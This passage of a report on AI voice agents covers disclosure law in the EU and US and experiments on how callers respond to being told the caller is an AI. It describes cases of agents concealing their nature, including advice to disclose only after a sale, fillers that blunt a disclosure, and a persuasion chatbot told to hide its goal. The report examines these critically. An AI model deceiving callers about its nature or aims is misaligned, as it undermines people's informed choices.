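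A firm that tells callers it is analysing their emotions must still comply with EU data protection law. The AI Act also generally bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and treats it as high-risk where it isn't banned. A speech-to-speech model that responds to tone without producing a stress score is harder to classify, but it may well meet the Act's definition of emotion recognition if the firm designed it to detect fear and slow down. A system that judges mood only from a transcript of the call probably wouldn't, because the words alone are not biometric data.

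### Marking live speech

Article 50 also requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark it in a form that software can detect. Providers of systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. This grace period did not apply to the spoken announcement.

The European Commission allows a possible exemption for live content that people consume immediately. The exemption applies only if nobody records, stores or passes on the content, marking is not technically feasible, and people know the content is AI-generated. The Commission's examples are video games and virtual reality, not phone calls. Banks and insurers routinely record calls, which seems to rule out the exemption for them. They should ask their voice supplier for a watermark that survives both the phone line and the recording software, and a tool that can detect it.

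Using a copy of a real person's voice may create a further duty. If a bank gives its agent the cloned voice of a well-known presenter, the voice could count as a "deep fake", which the bank, as deployer, would have to disclose as artificial. A clear opening statement could probably meet both duties if it doesn't leave callers thinking the presenter recorded the answers.

### Permission to call in the United States

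The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), a 1991 federal law, requires callers to have consent before they use an artificial or prerecorded voice to call a mobile or home number, except for emergencies and some other calls. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US phone regulator, ruled that AI voice cloning and similar technologies count as artificial voices.

The ruling did not ban AI voices or require them to identify themselves as AI. Callers using an artificial voice must say at the start who is responsible for the call, but "This is Harbor Home Security" satisfies that rule without mentioning AI. A firm that has consent to call can therefore leave out the AI under this rule. Disclosing the AI does not replace consent, so a firm that calls without consent breaks the law even if its agent's first words are "I'm an AI."

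Most of the financial risk comes from calling people without their consent. People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful. A thousand calls without consent could cost a firm at least $500,000.

The FCC exempts some bank calls to mobiles from the consent rule, including fraud alerts and data breach warnings. The bank may currently use only a number that the customer gave it. The draft order in the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), prepared for a meeting on 30 September, would relax that condition. It would also let firms choose a single method for people to withdraw consent, so telling an AI agent "stop calling me" might no longer be enough, depending on the method.

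### The FCC's disclosure proposal

In August 2024 the FCC proposed adding disclosure requirements to the consent rule. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) would require callers using an AI-generated voice to say so at the beginning of each call. When asking for consent to artificial-voice calls, they would also have to explain that these may include AI-generated calls.

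The proposal covers only outbound calls, so even if it became law, it wouldn't help a customer who calls a bank. The FCC explained that the TCPA doesn't extend to technology that answers inbound calls, and that it wanted to avoid burdening existing customer service systems.

The FCC also asked whether callers should use a special tone, and whether people should be able to refuse AI calls while still accepting other automated ones. It proposed exempting people with speech or hearing disabilities from the consent rule when they use an artificial voice to make calls. Without the exemption, a rule against unwanted robocalls could restrict someone who needs synthetic speech to call a friend.

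The FCC's plan to require callers to disclose their use of AI remains a proposal unless the agency adopts a final rule. None of the main changes listed in its September 2026 draft order would require that disclosure. A firm should check the proposal's file, FCC docket 23-362, before it launches an AI agent that makes calls.

### The petition on political calls

On 31 August 2026, Club for Growth, a political advocacy group, petitioned the FCC to relax its rules and allow noncommercial political artificial-voice calls to mobiles, including calls with AI-generated voices, without prior consent. The FCC invited comments until 5 October and replies until 19 October (*Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver*, 2026). These calls still need consent unless the FCC grants the request.

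Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, sets out the objections of the National Consumer Law Center, a consumer group, to the petition. The petition would limit callers to three calls in 30 days and give them ten days to act on a request to stop. The group argues that the limit would do little to reduce calls because it would apply to each campaign or committee separately, so twenty organisations could make 60 calls to the same voter in a month. Rouzer also warns that AI conversations could distort facts and push people towards extremism. The experiment by Frantzi and colleagues, in which a voice agent shifted opinions on feminism, gives some support to the concern about persuasion, though its participants had agreed to take part.

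### California's AB 1609

California's AB 1609 is the most detailed of these US rules for customer service calls. It became law on 28 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual US revenue and protects customers whose account address is in California.

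The law's definition of "chatbot" includes any AI with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses in customer service. Phone agents fit that definition, and other parts of the law refer to phone service directly.

A covered business may never represent its chatbot as human. It must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to think it is human. The disclosure has to be clear and conspicuous and in the medium of the conversation, so a notice on the website is not enough for a phone call. Disclosure takes about three seconds of speech, so making it is better than risking a dispute over whether a very robotic voice made it unnecessary.

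The law also gives customers a way to reach a person. During regular business hours, they must be able to ask for one through an ordinary spoken request, a menu choice or a similar command. The business then has to make a good faith effort to do one of two things:

- connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes of the request
- give the customer a specific appointment, within one business day of the request, for a person to call or connect.

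Pharmacies subject to a state rule on advising patients can instead return the call within one business hour. Once a customer has reached a person, the business must try to keep each wait to 15 minutes or less and the total wait to an hour or less.

These are targets, and commercially reasonable standards designed to meet them count as a good faith effort. The law also excuses failures caused by emergencies or events beyond the firm's control. An earlier version of the bill was stricter about appointments. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described it as requiring human service within 15 minutes, or within one hour by appointment. Labour groups supported the bill, while the California Bankers Association and the technology group TechNet opposed it.

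The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Only public prosecutors can bring a case, so a customer stuck with an agent can't sue under this law. The text doesn't specify whether each call is a separate violation. If it is, the penalty for 1,000 calls could approach $10 million, whereas treating a whole faulty system as one violation would make the penalty trivial for a firm of this size.

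Several kinds of communication are exempt, including hospitals' calls about care and billing, consumer reporting agencies, business-to-business lines, and some telecoms and water services that comply with other state rules. Banks have no general exemption, but the definition of "services" excludes those with a free option and paid upgrades, so a bank might argue that a free account is not covered.

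### Health calls and other state rules

In California, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI for messages about a patient's clinical information must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person. In a spoken message, the disclaimer must come at both the start and the end. These requirements don't apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message.

AB 1979, which became law two days after AB 1609, is sometimes confused with this rule. The summary in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) attributes the disclaimer to the new law, but the official digest on the same page lists the disclaimer as existing law. AB 1979 prohibits these providers from using AI for clinical work that requires a licence. It also places businesses that offer certain health chatbots under California's medical privacy law, but it does not set a general rule for phone agents.

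California's AB 2905, passed in 2024, applies to equipment that dials numbers and plays prerecorded messages. A natural voice has to introduce the message and say whether the message uses an artificial voice. It is unclear how far the law applies to an AI agent that composes its replies during the call.

Utah requires businesses using generative AI in consumer transactions to disclose it when a person clearly asks. People in state-licensed occupations must also disclose it at the start of high-risk interactions, such as those involving health data or personal financial advice, and must do so aloud if the conversation is spoken.

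A Texas bill, House Bill 914, would require businesses to tell people when they are talking to AI, a duty that now covers government agencies, according to 600 ESPN El Paso's *Texas Wants Businesses to Tell You When You're Talking to AI*. The bill was filed for the 2027 session and would take effect on 1 September 2027 if passed as written.

| US rule | Calls it covers | Is an AI announcement required? | Status in December 2026 |
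|---|---|---|---|
| TCPA consent rule | Outbound calls with an artificial voice | No | In force |
| FCC disclosure proposal | Outbound calls with an AI voice | Yes, at the start | Proposal |
| California AB 1609 | Customer service by large firms | Yes, if people could be misled | Law, effective 1 January 2027 |
| California clinical messages | AI messages about clinical information | Yes, at the start and end | In force |
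| California AB 2905 | Automated calls with prerecorded messages | Yes, before the message | In force |
| Utah | Consumer transactions and some licensed services | When asked, or at the start if high-risk | In force |
| Texas HB 914 | AI interactions with consumers | Yes, by the start | Bill |

### An inbound call to a bank

Suppose a large bank has customers in Dublin and Sacramento, and one in each city rings in January 2027 to dispute a card payment. The bank built the agent and records its calls. Both customers could hear the same opening:

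> "Hello, this is Northgate Bank. You're speaking to an AI, not a person. You can ask for a person at any time."

For the Dublin customer, the first two sentences meet the EU duty to announce the AI. A dispute is close to complaints handling, one of the riskier settings, so the agent should repeat that it is an AI before it takes a formal complaint or after a long interruption. If the bank also measures stress in the customer's voice, it must tell the customer separately and have a lawful basis for the measurement. Because the bank keeps the recording, it should assume that the agent's speech needs a machine-readable mark.

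The TCPA doesn't require consent for the Sacramento call, because the customer made it. AB 1609 governs the announcement and the request for a person. If the customer says "I want to talk to someone" at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday, the bank should try to connect the call by 10:15 a.m. or offer a specific appointment by 10 a.m. on Wednesday. An agent that answers "I can help you with that" and carries on has not met the request. At 3 a.m., outside the bank's business hours, the law doesn't require a person to be available, but the agent still can't pose as one.

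### An outbound sales call

Suppose a home security company wants an AI agent to call people in the US and sell alarms. Before working on the agent's script, the company should remove from its contact list every number for which it has no record of written consent. FCC rules require that consent for sales calls with an artificial voice, so calls to those numbers would be unlawful however well the agent handled the conversation.

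The agent can then begin:

> "Hello, I'm an AI, not a person, calling for Harbor Home Security about alarm systems. Is it all right to continue?"

Giving the company's name satisfies the federal rule on identifying the caller. Announcing the AI goes beyond current federal consent rules but would meet the FCC's proposal. It is less clear whether California's AB 1609 applies. The law covers service to prospective customers, but residency under it depends on account address, and someone who has never bought an alarm has no account. The company should announce the AI anyway, because otherwise it would be using an ambiguity in the law to mislead people. It also needs to check whether its dialling equipment falls under AB 2905, because that law requires a natural voice, which an AI introduction can't replace.

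For calls to people in the EU, the same opening meets the guidelines' expectation that an agent say it is an AI and whom it represents. EU privacy law also requires the company to get consent before an automated system makes a marketing call, so asking "Is it all right to continue?" during the call is too late. If the person says no, the agent should end the call and record the refusal so that another agent doesn't call them the next day.

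## What callers do when told they are speaking to an AI

In the best-known experiment, published in 2019, telling people at the start of a sales call that they were speaking to an AI cut purchases by about 80%. Later studies found smaller losses, and in one of them the announcement reduced replies but did not detectably reduce business. These studies all tested calls that an organisation made or arranged. Someone who rings an insurer about a burst pipe has more reason to stay on the line than someone who picks up a sales call, so the results may overstate the losses on inbound calls.

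### Selling a loan

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a person or a voice agent. Leeuwis reports in *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?* that the customers had good credit and had made 11 of the 12 monthly payments on a loan from an Asian online lender. The caller offered to renew the loan on special terms available for 24 hours. The lender had trained the agent on recordings from its call centre, and 97% of customers did not notice that it was a machine.

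One group of customers spoke to staff from the best-performing fifth of the call centre, and another spoke to staff from the worst-performing fifth. The other four groups spoke to the agent. Depending on the group, it said it was an AI before the conversation, after the conversation, after the customer had decided, or not at all.

When a lender's AI agent did not identify itself, it sold as well as the best staff and about four times as well as the weakest. When it identified itself first, purchases fell by 79.7% in relative terms. If 10% of customers bought from the unannounced agent, for example, about 2% would buy from the announced one and about 2.5% from the weakest staff. The announced agent therefore did roughly as well as the lender's weakest staff.

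More than 56% of customers hung up after the announcement, but this explains only part of the lost sales. Suppose the agent would sell 100 loans without an announcement. If the customers who hang up are as likely to buy as everyone else, losing 56% of customers would leave 44 sales. The actual drop in sales would leave only 20, so customers who stayed on the line also bought less than half as often as usual. Some customers also hang up when there is no announcement, so hang-ups may explain even less of the loss.

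Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, and their calls were shorter. They thought the agent was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although customers who weren't told spoke to the same agent. Luo and colleagues conclude that people hold a subjective bias against machines. In the Fox School of Business' *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don't reveal it's a chatbot* (2020), Luo compares customers' reactions to the wariness of robots in films such as *The Terminator*. The drop in sales was smaller among customers who had already used AI apps.

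The agent sold almost as well as the best staff when it disclosed that it was an AI after the customer had decided, but less well when it did so at the end of the conversation, before the decision. Leeuwis therefore advises firms to disclose only after the decision. This conflicts with the EU guidelines, which call for disclosure at the start. It also means that customers learn they were speaking to an AI too late for it to affect their decision, unless the firm lets them cancel.

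### Offering work to truck drivers

Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, tested disclosure announcements on 11,000 drivers registered with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches trucks with loads. A voice agent called each driver, asked whether they still drove a particular route and offered a load. If the driver was interested, a person would call back about the price. The platform usually offered each load to about ten drivers, so saying yes didn't guarantee the job.

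Each driver heard one of six versions, chosen at random. The estimates below are for a driver with typical characteristics and come from the online appendix by Xu and colleagues.

| Version of the call | Drivers who replied | Drivers who said they would take the load |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 85.0% | 35.4% |
| Announcement | 73.9% | 36.2% |
| Interjections ("well", "super") | 90.6% | 45.5% |
| Fillers ("that, uh") | 92.3% | 55.1% |
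| Interjections and fillers | 92.3% | 48.7% |
| Interjections, fillers and announcement | 86.8% | 50.4% |

The paper's main finding is that the announcement reduced responses by "around 11%". The response rate fell by 11.1 percentage points, or about 13% relative to the plain version. Drivers heard the announcement only after picking up, so "responding" seems to mean saying something back.

Acceptances, shown in the last column, matter more to the platform, and the announcement made no detectable difference to them. Out of 1,000 drivers, about 850 would reply to a call without the announcement and 354 would accept the load. With the announcement, 739 would reply and 362 would accept. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, a true fall in acceptances of more than about 2.4 percentage points is unlikely. Most of the drivers who dropped out would apparently have turned the load down anyway.

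Humanlike speech had a much larger effect on acceptances. Fillers alone raised acceptances by almost 20 points. Calls with fillers also ran longer, while interjections alone did not significantly change call length. Drivers also gave the agent more information when it used fillers, so Xu and colleagues suggest that humanlike speech increased drivers' trust.

Adding the announcement to the humanlike version lowered the reply rate by 5.5 points, about half as much as adding it to the plain version, and again had no significant effect on acceptances. UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design* concludes that a firm can be honest and still perform well if it pairs the announcement with humanlike speech. After YunYou Freight adopted the changes, the reply rate rose by 6.8 points and the acceptance rate by 12.4 among 572 drivers called both before and after.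 There was no comparison group, so other changes over the same months may have contributed to the increases.

The announcement was ambiguous. The agent first said, "I am an AI customer service from YunYou Logistics," using a Chinese term that literally means "intelligent customer service". After the driver answered, it said, "I am the dispatcher from YunYou Logistics." A driver could easily have thought that a machine had placed the call and a person had taken over, so the experiment is a poor test of a blunt statement such as "You're speaking to an AI, not a person."

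### Surveys, interviews and hospital calls

In other studies, people learned at the start that they were talking to an AI, and many carried on. In *AI Telephone Surveying*, Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025) had an AI call 104 members of a US survey panel. These panel members had all chosen to take surveys by phone, were paid for completing them, and had not opted out of automated ones. They heard in the introduction that they were speaking to an AI and could stop.

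In the second of two rounds, 70 people picked up. Of these, 29 hung up during the introduction and 30 (43%) finished the survey, which had up to 123 questions. No comparison group got the same call from a person or an unannounced AI, so we can't tell how many of the 29 hung up because of the AI; some may have been busy. Of those who finished, 86% rated the experience neutral or better, but the people who disliked it most had probably already hung up.

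In the largest study, *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 67,000 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI, or a choice between the two. The AI said immediately that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the decision.

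Only 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, while technical problems affected 7% of interviews. In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants received job offers, compared with 8.70% in the human group, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also more likely to start the job and stay for a month. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel report that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive than those hired after human interviews.

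When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI. This figure is hard to interpret because the AI called those who hadn't chosen in time, explained how it worked and asked them to choose. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* gives three possible reasons for the preference: applicants may have thought the AI fairer, its interviews were more standardised, and it was always available. In a survey with a 14% completion rate, applicants interviewed by the AI found the interview less natural than those interviewed by people did, but fewer reported gender discrimination (3.30% compared with 5.98%). Both groups were about equally likely to recommend the firm.

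*Utilizing an AI-assisted virtual agent for pre-procedural patient calling* describes an AI agent that phoned patients before heart procedures. Of 806 calls, 86.4% reached the end, 7.7% stopped because of patient-related problems and 6.0% stopped because of errors by the AI. Many of the calls that reached the end still needed staff, who took over 12.2% of all calls and rang back after another 37.7% to clarify something. Only 36.6% of all calls needed no further help from a person.

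The weekly completion rate rose from 58.3% to 92% during those three months. *Voice AI Supports Pre-Procedural Cardiac Calls* attributes the increase to several changes, including a text message before the call, the use of a hospital phone number and simpler identity checks. These changes gave patients better reasons to trust the call without making the agent sound more human.

An agent can also be useful without passing as a person. *Automated Calls Added to SMS Reminders Reduce Missed Appointments Among High-Risk Patients* describes a randomised trial that added calls from an older type of system, IVR, to text reminders. The results imply that the calls increased completed appointments by 1.9 percentage points. The improvement continued over the next six months, across more than 244,000 patients.

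### Why the losses differ

The studies that told people about the AI produced very different results.

| Study | Reason for the call | Reaction to the announcement | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Sell a loan renewal | More than 56% hung up | 79.7% fewer purchases than from the unannounced agent |
| Xu and colleagues | Offer a load to a driver | Replies fell from 85% to 74% | No detectable change in acceptances |
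| Leybzon and colleagues | Conduct a paid survey | 41% of those who picked up left during the introduction | None |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Interview a job applicant | 5% refused to talk to an AI | More job offers than with human interviewers |

The most obvious explanation is that some people wanted the call more than others. Applicants who hang up on an interviewer risk losing a job, while borrowers who hang up on a salesperson are only ending a call they didn't want. Drivers fall in between, because they had joined a platform to find loads. This explanation fits all four studies, but they also differ in country, year and technology, so it remains a hypothesis. No experiment has used the same agent and announcement for both a sales call and a service call.

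Prior contact can't be the whole explanation, because Luo's borrowers had dealt with the lender for almost a year and most still hung up. People may answer a call from a firm they know without wanting to be sold something. Knowing the firm may help more when they have reason to expect the call, as the hospital's patients did after a text message.

The kind of request probably matters as well. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI callers were substantially less effective than people at getting borrowers to make late payments. Switching to human callers after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later, borrowers first called by AI had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment. They were also more likely to miss later payments. The experiment compared AI callers with human callers, so it didn't test whether telling borrowers they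 were speaking to an AI made a difference. It suggests that an AI may do worse when it asks for something costly, perhaps because people feel less bound by a promise to a machine.

Wording could explain some of the differences. After its announcement, the job interviewer told applicants that a human would decide, which answers their most likely worry. The survey introduction followed its announcement with an offer to stop, which practically invites people to leave. The freight agent's announcement was vague. None of the studies varied only the announcement's wording, so we don't know how many more people would stay on the call if it were better.

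There is more evidence on how the quality of the technology affects participation. In the first round of Leybzon and colleagues' survey, the AI stuttered, paused for too long and sometimes waited for an answer while the person waited for a question. Of those who picked up, 42% got past the introduction. After the researchers fixed these faults, 59% did. Among those who started the survey, the share who finished rose from 32% to 73%, or to 57% if we count only surveys of the original length. But the second round also took place on weekdays instead of over a weekend and used different questions, and the researchers called the same 104 people, some of whom had already encountered the AI.

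Delays may be especially damaging once callers have been told they are speaking to an AI. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI interviewers, cites research suggesting that people tolerate pauses less when they know the interviewer is an AI. Callers can take an AI's silence as a malfunction, even when they would assume that a silent person was thinking.

The losses may shrink as people become more familiar with AI. Customers in Luo's study were less put off if they had used AI apps, and far more people have used AI since then. The freight experiment is also older than its publication date suggests, because the platform had adopted the results by December 2022. However, familiarity may not help with callers whose previous AI agents failed to solve their problems.

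### Prejudice or informed refusal

Luo and colleagues treat the lost sales mainly as a bias to overcome. They argue that the agent was objectively competent, since it sold as well as the best staff, and that customers thought less of it only when they learned it was an AI. In INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), Luo adds that agents could benefit consumers, because firms that save on labour can charge less. On this view, a customer who hangs up may lose a good loan because of a false belief about machines.

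The experiment's measure of competence is weak because it counts only purchases, which matter to the lender. Borrowers need to know whether a loan is worth having, but the experiment did not measure whether customers understood the terms or were glad a year later that they had renewed. It also did not test the lower prices that a firm could offer.

The other reading is that the announcement did what it should. Almost nobody knew they were talking to a machine until they heard it, and most people left once they knew. If 10% of customers buy without the announcement and 2% buy with it, then about eight in ten of the sales made without it depend on customers not knowing they are talking to a machine. A firm can hardly claim that this fact is unimportant to customers.

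One objection is that an informed choice can still be prejudiced. If customers bought less from a salesperson because of a Spanish accent, like that of the tutor Jones and Zellou's students thought less competent, we wouldn't defend their choice just because it was informed. But we would object mainly because it harmed the salesperson. When the seller is software, a mistaken refusal mostly harms the customer, and customers are generally entitled to refuse a loan for bad reasons.

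The freight experiment somewhat supports the second reading, because most of the drivers lost to the announcement would have said no anyway. The job interviews are evidence against a general aversion to machines. Luo's results are harder to fit into either account. The loss was smaller among people who had used AI, which suggests that unfamiliarity played a part, but those people might also have been keener on technology and on borrowing online.

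Callers may have good reason to doubt an AI's competence on service calls. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tested current voice agents on deliberately hard customer service calls with simulated callers. The agents completed between 17.3% and 44.7% of the tasks. In 54.2% of the calls where the simulated caller thought the task was done, the result failed a check.

Suppose waiting for and talking to a person takes ten minutes, and trying the AI takes four. Starting with the AI saves time on average only if it succeeds more than 40% of the time. The best agent in the test would barely pass that threshold, and most callers who tried the weakest would lose time. A caller who hears "AI" and immediately asks for a person may therefore be choosing sensibly. The calculation changes if tasks are easier or the queue is longer, and it assumes that callers notice when the AI has failed.

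An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by telling some customers only that the caller is an AI, and giving others accurate evidence of its competence as well, such as how often its explanations of loan terms had proved correct. If the lost sales came from a mistaken belief about competence, the second group should buy more. If customers don't want a machine to sell them a loan, the evidence should make little difference.

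The lender could also wait until after the sale to tell every customer that they had spoken to an AI, then let them cancel without a fee. If many cancelled, that would show the information mattered even to people who had heard the whole offer. A low number would be harder to interpret, because people often stick with a decision to avoid the trouble of changing it.

Until someone runs such tests, a fall in sales shows that the announcement hurts the firm, but not whether it hurts customers. For unsolicited sales calls, the second reading is more convincing, since the firm interrupted the customer and wants their money. A hang-up is more serious when the call is about a heart procedure, because the patient may miss instructions they need. The hospital can address this by texting the patient in advance and offering a quick way to reach a nurse, while still disclosing that the caller is an AI.

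### Whether fillers undo the announcement

To solve this, the freight platform made the agent sound more human after it had admitted being an AI. UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School calls this "honest mimicry" and says drivers trusted the agent even when they knew it was an AI. That may be true, but the appendix reports replies, call length, acceptances and information given, not what drivers believed they were talking to. Given the fillers and the line about being the dispatcher, some drivers may have stopped believing the announcement or never taken it in.

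The fillers have a reasonable defence: the agent had said it was an AI, the conversation probably felt less awkward, and a driver who accepted might get paid work. People also enjoy many things that imitate humans without anyone deceiving them.

But the fillers did not reflect real doubt. In one call, the agent said "that, uh…" before naming Shenzhen, although the route came straight from the order. With the announcement, the humanlike speech also raised acceptances to 50.4%, from 36.2% with the plain speech, although it gave drivers no better reason to say yes.

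Whether fillers such as "uh" undo the announcement depends on its purpose. If it is meant only to tell people that they are speaking to an AI, fillers undo it if they reduce the share of people who know this afterwards. If it is also meant to help people judge how far to trust the speaker, knowing that it is an AI isn't enough, because a driver may know that the agent is software and still respond to its "uh" as though a dispatcher were thinking.

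The insurer can keep callers on the line in better ways, such as shortening delays, solving their problem and offering to connect them to a person. It has little reason to add fillers, especially just before it asks callers for a decision.

### Revealing what the AI is trying to do

Knowing that a speaker is an AI may do little to reduce its influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* with 1,500 UK adults in July 2026. Each person had a short text conversation with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The researchers measured support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after.

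One group saw no label. A second saw a prominent notice, before and during the chat, that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same notice and the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for a particular position, use a particular method, and keep its goal hidden.

Support rose by 12.6 points without an AI notice and by 13.1 points with one. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of the notice bigger than 3.7 points in either direction. Support rose by only 6.3 points among people who also saw the instructions. They argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and viewed the campaign behind it less favorably.

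This result is compatible with the 80% fall in loan sales because the chat label gave people little new information. At least 98% of the people in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they were chatting with an AI, whereas 97% of the lender's customers had not noticed they were talking to one. Customers could also hang up after the phone announcement, while the chat experiment required at least two exchanges, so it couldn't measure how many people would have left.

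Because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested only text, the size of the effect may not carry over to speech. The third group also learned three things at once, and the order to hide the goal may have done more damage than the goal itself. Reading a page of instructions aloud would be absurd, but the main point fits into eight seconds:

> "I'm an AI, not a person, calling for Northgate Bank. My job is to persuade you to renew your loan."

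The second sentence may add little on an obvious sales call, for the same reason the AI label added little in the chat. It would be more useful when the agent's purpose isn't obvious. A customer who rings to cancel a policy may think the agent is there to process the request, when the insurer has told it to talk people out of leaving. An agent that said "I'm an AI, and I've got an offer to persuade you to stay. Do you want to hear it, or shall I cancel now?" would give the customer the information they need and an easy way to refuse.

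### Testing an announcement on real callers

The insurer can't learn from the loan experiment how its own callers will react, but it can test different announcements on them. Some callers could hear only "You're speaking to an AI, not a person." Others could also hear that they can ask for a person at any time, or which questions the agent handles well. Every version should use the same voice and agent. The law may not allow the insurer to include a group that hears no announcement.

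Measuring only hang-ups would be misleading, because if the offer of a person makes more callers leave the AI, it may also get more of them to someone who can help. The insurer should follow each caller for a week, including those who hung up and rang back, and record whether they got a correct answer. It should report the results per 1,000 callers, since a 50% increase in hang-ups could mean a rise from two to three or from 200 to 300.

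A trial comparing versions of the disclosure would need about 1,800 callers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 87% in the share who stay on the line. Asking callers afterwards whether a person or an AI had answered would show whether the version that keeps the most callers on the line also leaves the most callers mistaken.

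## What people reveal to an automated voice

Callers who stay on the line after learning that the speaker is an AI still have to decide how much to tell it. For decades, survey researchers have compared what people tell human interviewers with what they tell machines, because respondents tend to give answers that make them look good. This tendency is called social desirability bias. If more people admit to heavy drinking to a machine than to a human interviewer, researchers usually assume that the answers given to the machine are more honest.

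### Sensitive questions on the phone

In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) asked recent graduates about their academic history and checked the answers against university records. They randomly assigned each graduate to a human interviewer on the phone, an interactive voice response (IVR) system or a web form. Answers were least accurate with the interviewer, more accurate with IVR and most accurate on the web, so removing the voice as well as the human seems to have improved accuracy further.

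*Does Voice Matter?* (Couper, Singer and Tourangeau, 2004) tested whether the kind of voice made a difference. Human interviewers phoned people in Michigan and asked a few background questions. They then either continued the interview or switched the person to an interactive voice response (IVR) system, which used a recording of a person or one of two synthetic voices. 400 people finished with an interviewer and 996 with the IVR system. Court records showed that some of them had recently declared bankruptcy.

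| Answer | Live interviewer | Recorded person | More humanlike synthetic voice | More machine-like synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks several times a week or more | 13.5% | 16.4% | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| Has smoked marijuana | 26.1% | 31.2% | 32.0% | 31.9% |
| Bought or rented an X-rated film in the past year | 4.3% | 7.6% | 7.9% | 9.8% |
| Bankrupt, and said so | 74.0% | 75.8% | 79.4% | 73.7% |
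| Bankrupt, but denied it | 18.7% | 9.2% | 7.1% | 9.3% |
| Bankrupt, and didn't answer | 7.3% | 15.0% | 13.5% | 17.0% |

People admitted more to the interactive voice response (IVR) system on about half of the sensitive measures, with no significant difference on the rest. The type of voice and its gender made no consistent difference.

About the same share of people admitted to bankruptcy in every group, but with the machine, fewer lied and more skipped the question by pressing a key. A missing answer misleads a firm less than a false one, and it lets the caller keep something private without lying.

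Of the 1,304 people transferred to the automated system, 23.6% left before the end, nearly half of them during the transfer. These departures seem unlikely to explain the extra admissions. For them to do so, only about 8% of those who left could have smoked marijuana, compared with 32% of those who stayed.

Participation can fall much further when no human introduces the automated system. *Easy, Informative, and Cheap?* compared robocalls with human interviewers among 12,017 people who had received help from a charity. Consent was 92% lower with robocalls, and some people said they hung up because they mistrusted automated calls. Even if an automated system gets franker answers from the few people who stay, it may still collect less information overall.

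### Less judgement, more company

An automated voice could make people more or less candid. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), a paper on conversational interfaces, describes research in which people felt less judged by a machine than by a person. But they may feel more judged as the machine gains social presence, the sense of dealing with somebody. A more humanlike appearance or exact recall of what the user said earlier can have this effect. Findings on social presence conflict, according to the paper.

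*Social Presence in Web Surveys* (Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger, 2001) had already noted this conflict. Researchers on computer interfaces expected humanlike cues to make people react as they would to a person, while survey researchers found that people stayed candid with computers even when the computers had voices. Clifford Nass and his colleagues, who developed the idea of computers as social actors, later gave 100 people a survey about sex. According to Couper and colleagues, people refused more questions when the voice was synthetic than when it was recorded. That result deserves less weight than the Michigan experiment because it came from five groups of about 20 people, while the Michigan experiment had more than 300 people for each type of voice.

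However, the Michigan experiment created little social presence. Listeners rated the recorded person 3.9 out of 5 for how human it sounded and the most mechanical voice 2.4, but all three surveys felt to them about equally like dealing with a machine (3.7 to 3.8 out of 5). None of the voices could follow up an answer or say "I understand". The experiment is good evidence that changing the voice of a fixed script doesn't matter much, but a voice agent that holds a conversation might be different.

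### Agents that can follow up

Gallup has attempted more than half a million calls with AI interviewers in seven languages. In *Gallup Launches Research on AI Phone Interviewing*, Marlar and Leon say it is still unclear whether people answer these agents as they would a human interviewer or a web form. An agent that sounds convincingly human could bring back the bias that automation was supposed to remove.

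*Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (Maurya, 2026) reports a survey of 315 married women in rural India. The ten questions became increasingly sensitive, ending with periods, contraception and who would decide whether to have another child.

| Method | Average share of questions answered |
|---|---|
| Local volunteer reading from a paper form | 46% |
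| Web form | 51% |
| Phone agent with a neutral voice | 74% |
| Phone agent with respectful greetings, slower speech and repeated reminders that women could skip questions | 83% |
| The same agent with local dialect, a female voice and sounds such as "hmm" | 89% |

On this evidence, social presence helped. But Maurya did not assign the methods at random, and only three or four volunteers ran each one, so a few good volunteers could have changed the results. The agents also differed in several ways at once, so the reminders about skipping may have mattered more than the "hmm". People may be more willing to continue if they know they can refuse. Some of the answers may also have been dishonest.

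Other studies of conversational agents measure different things, which explains some of the disagreement:

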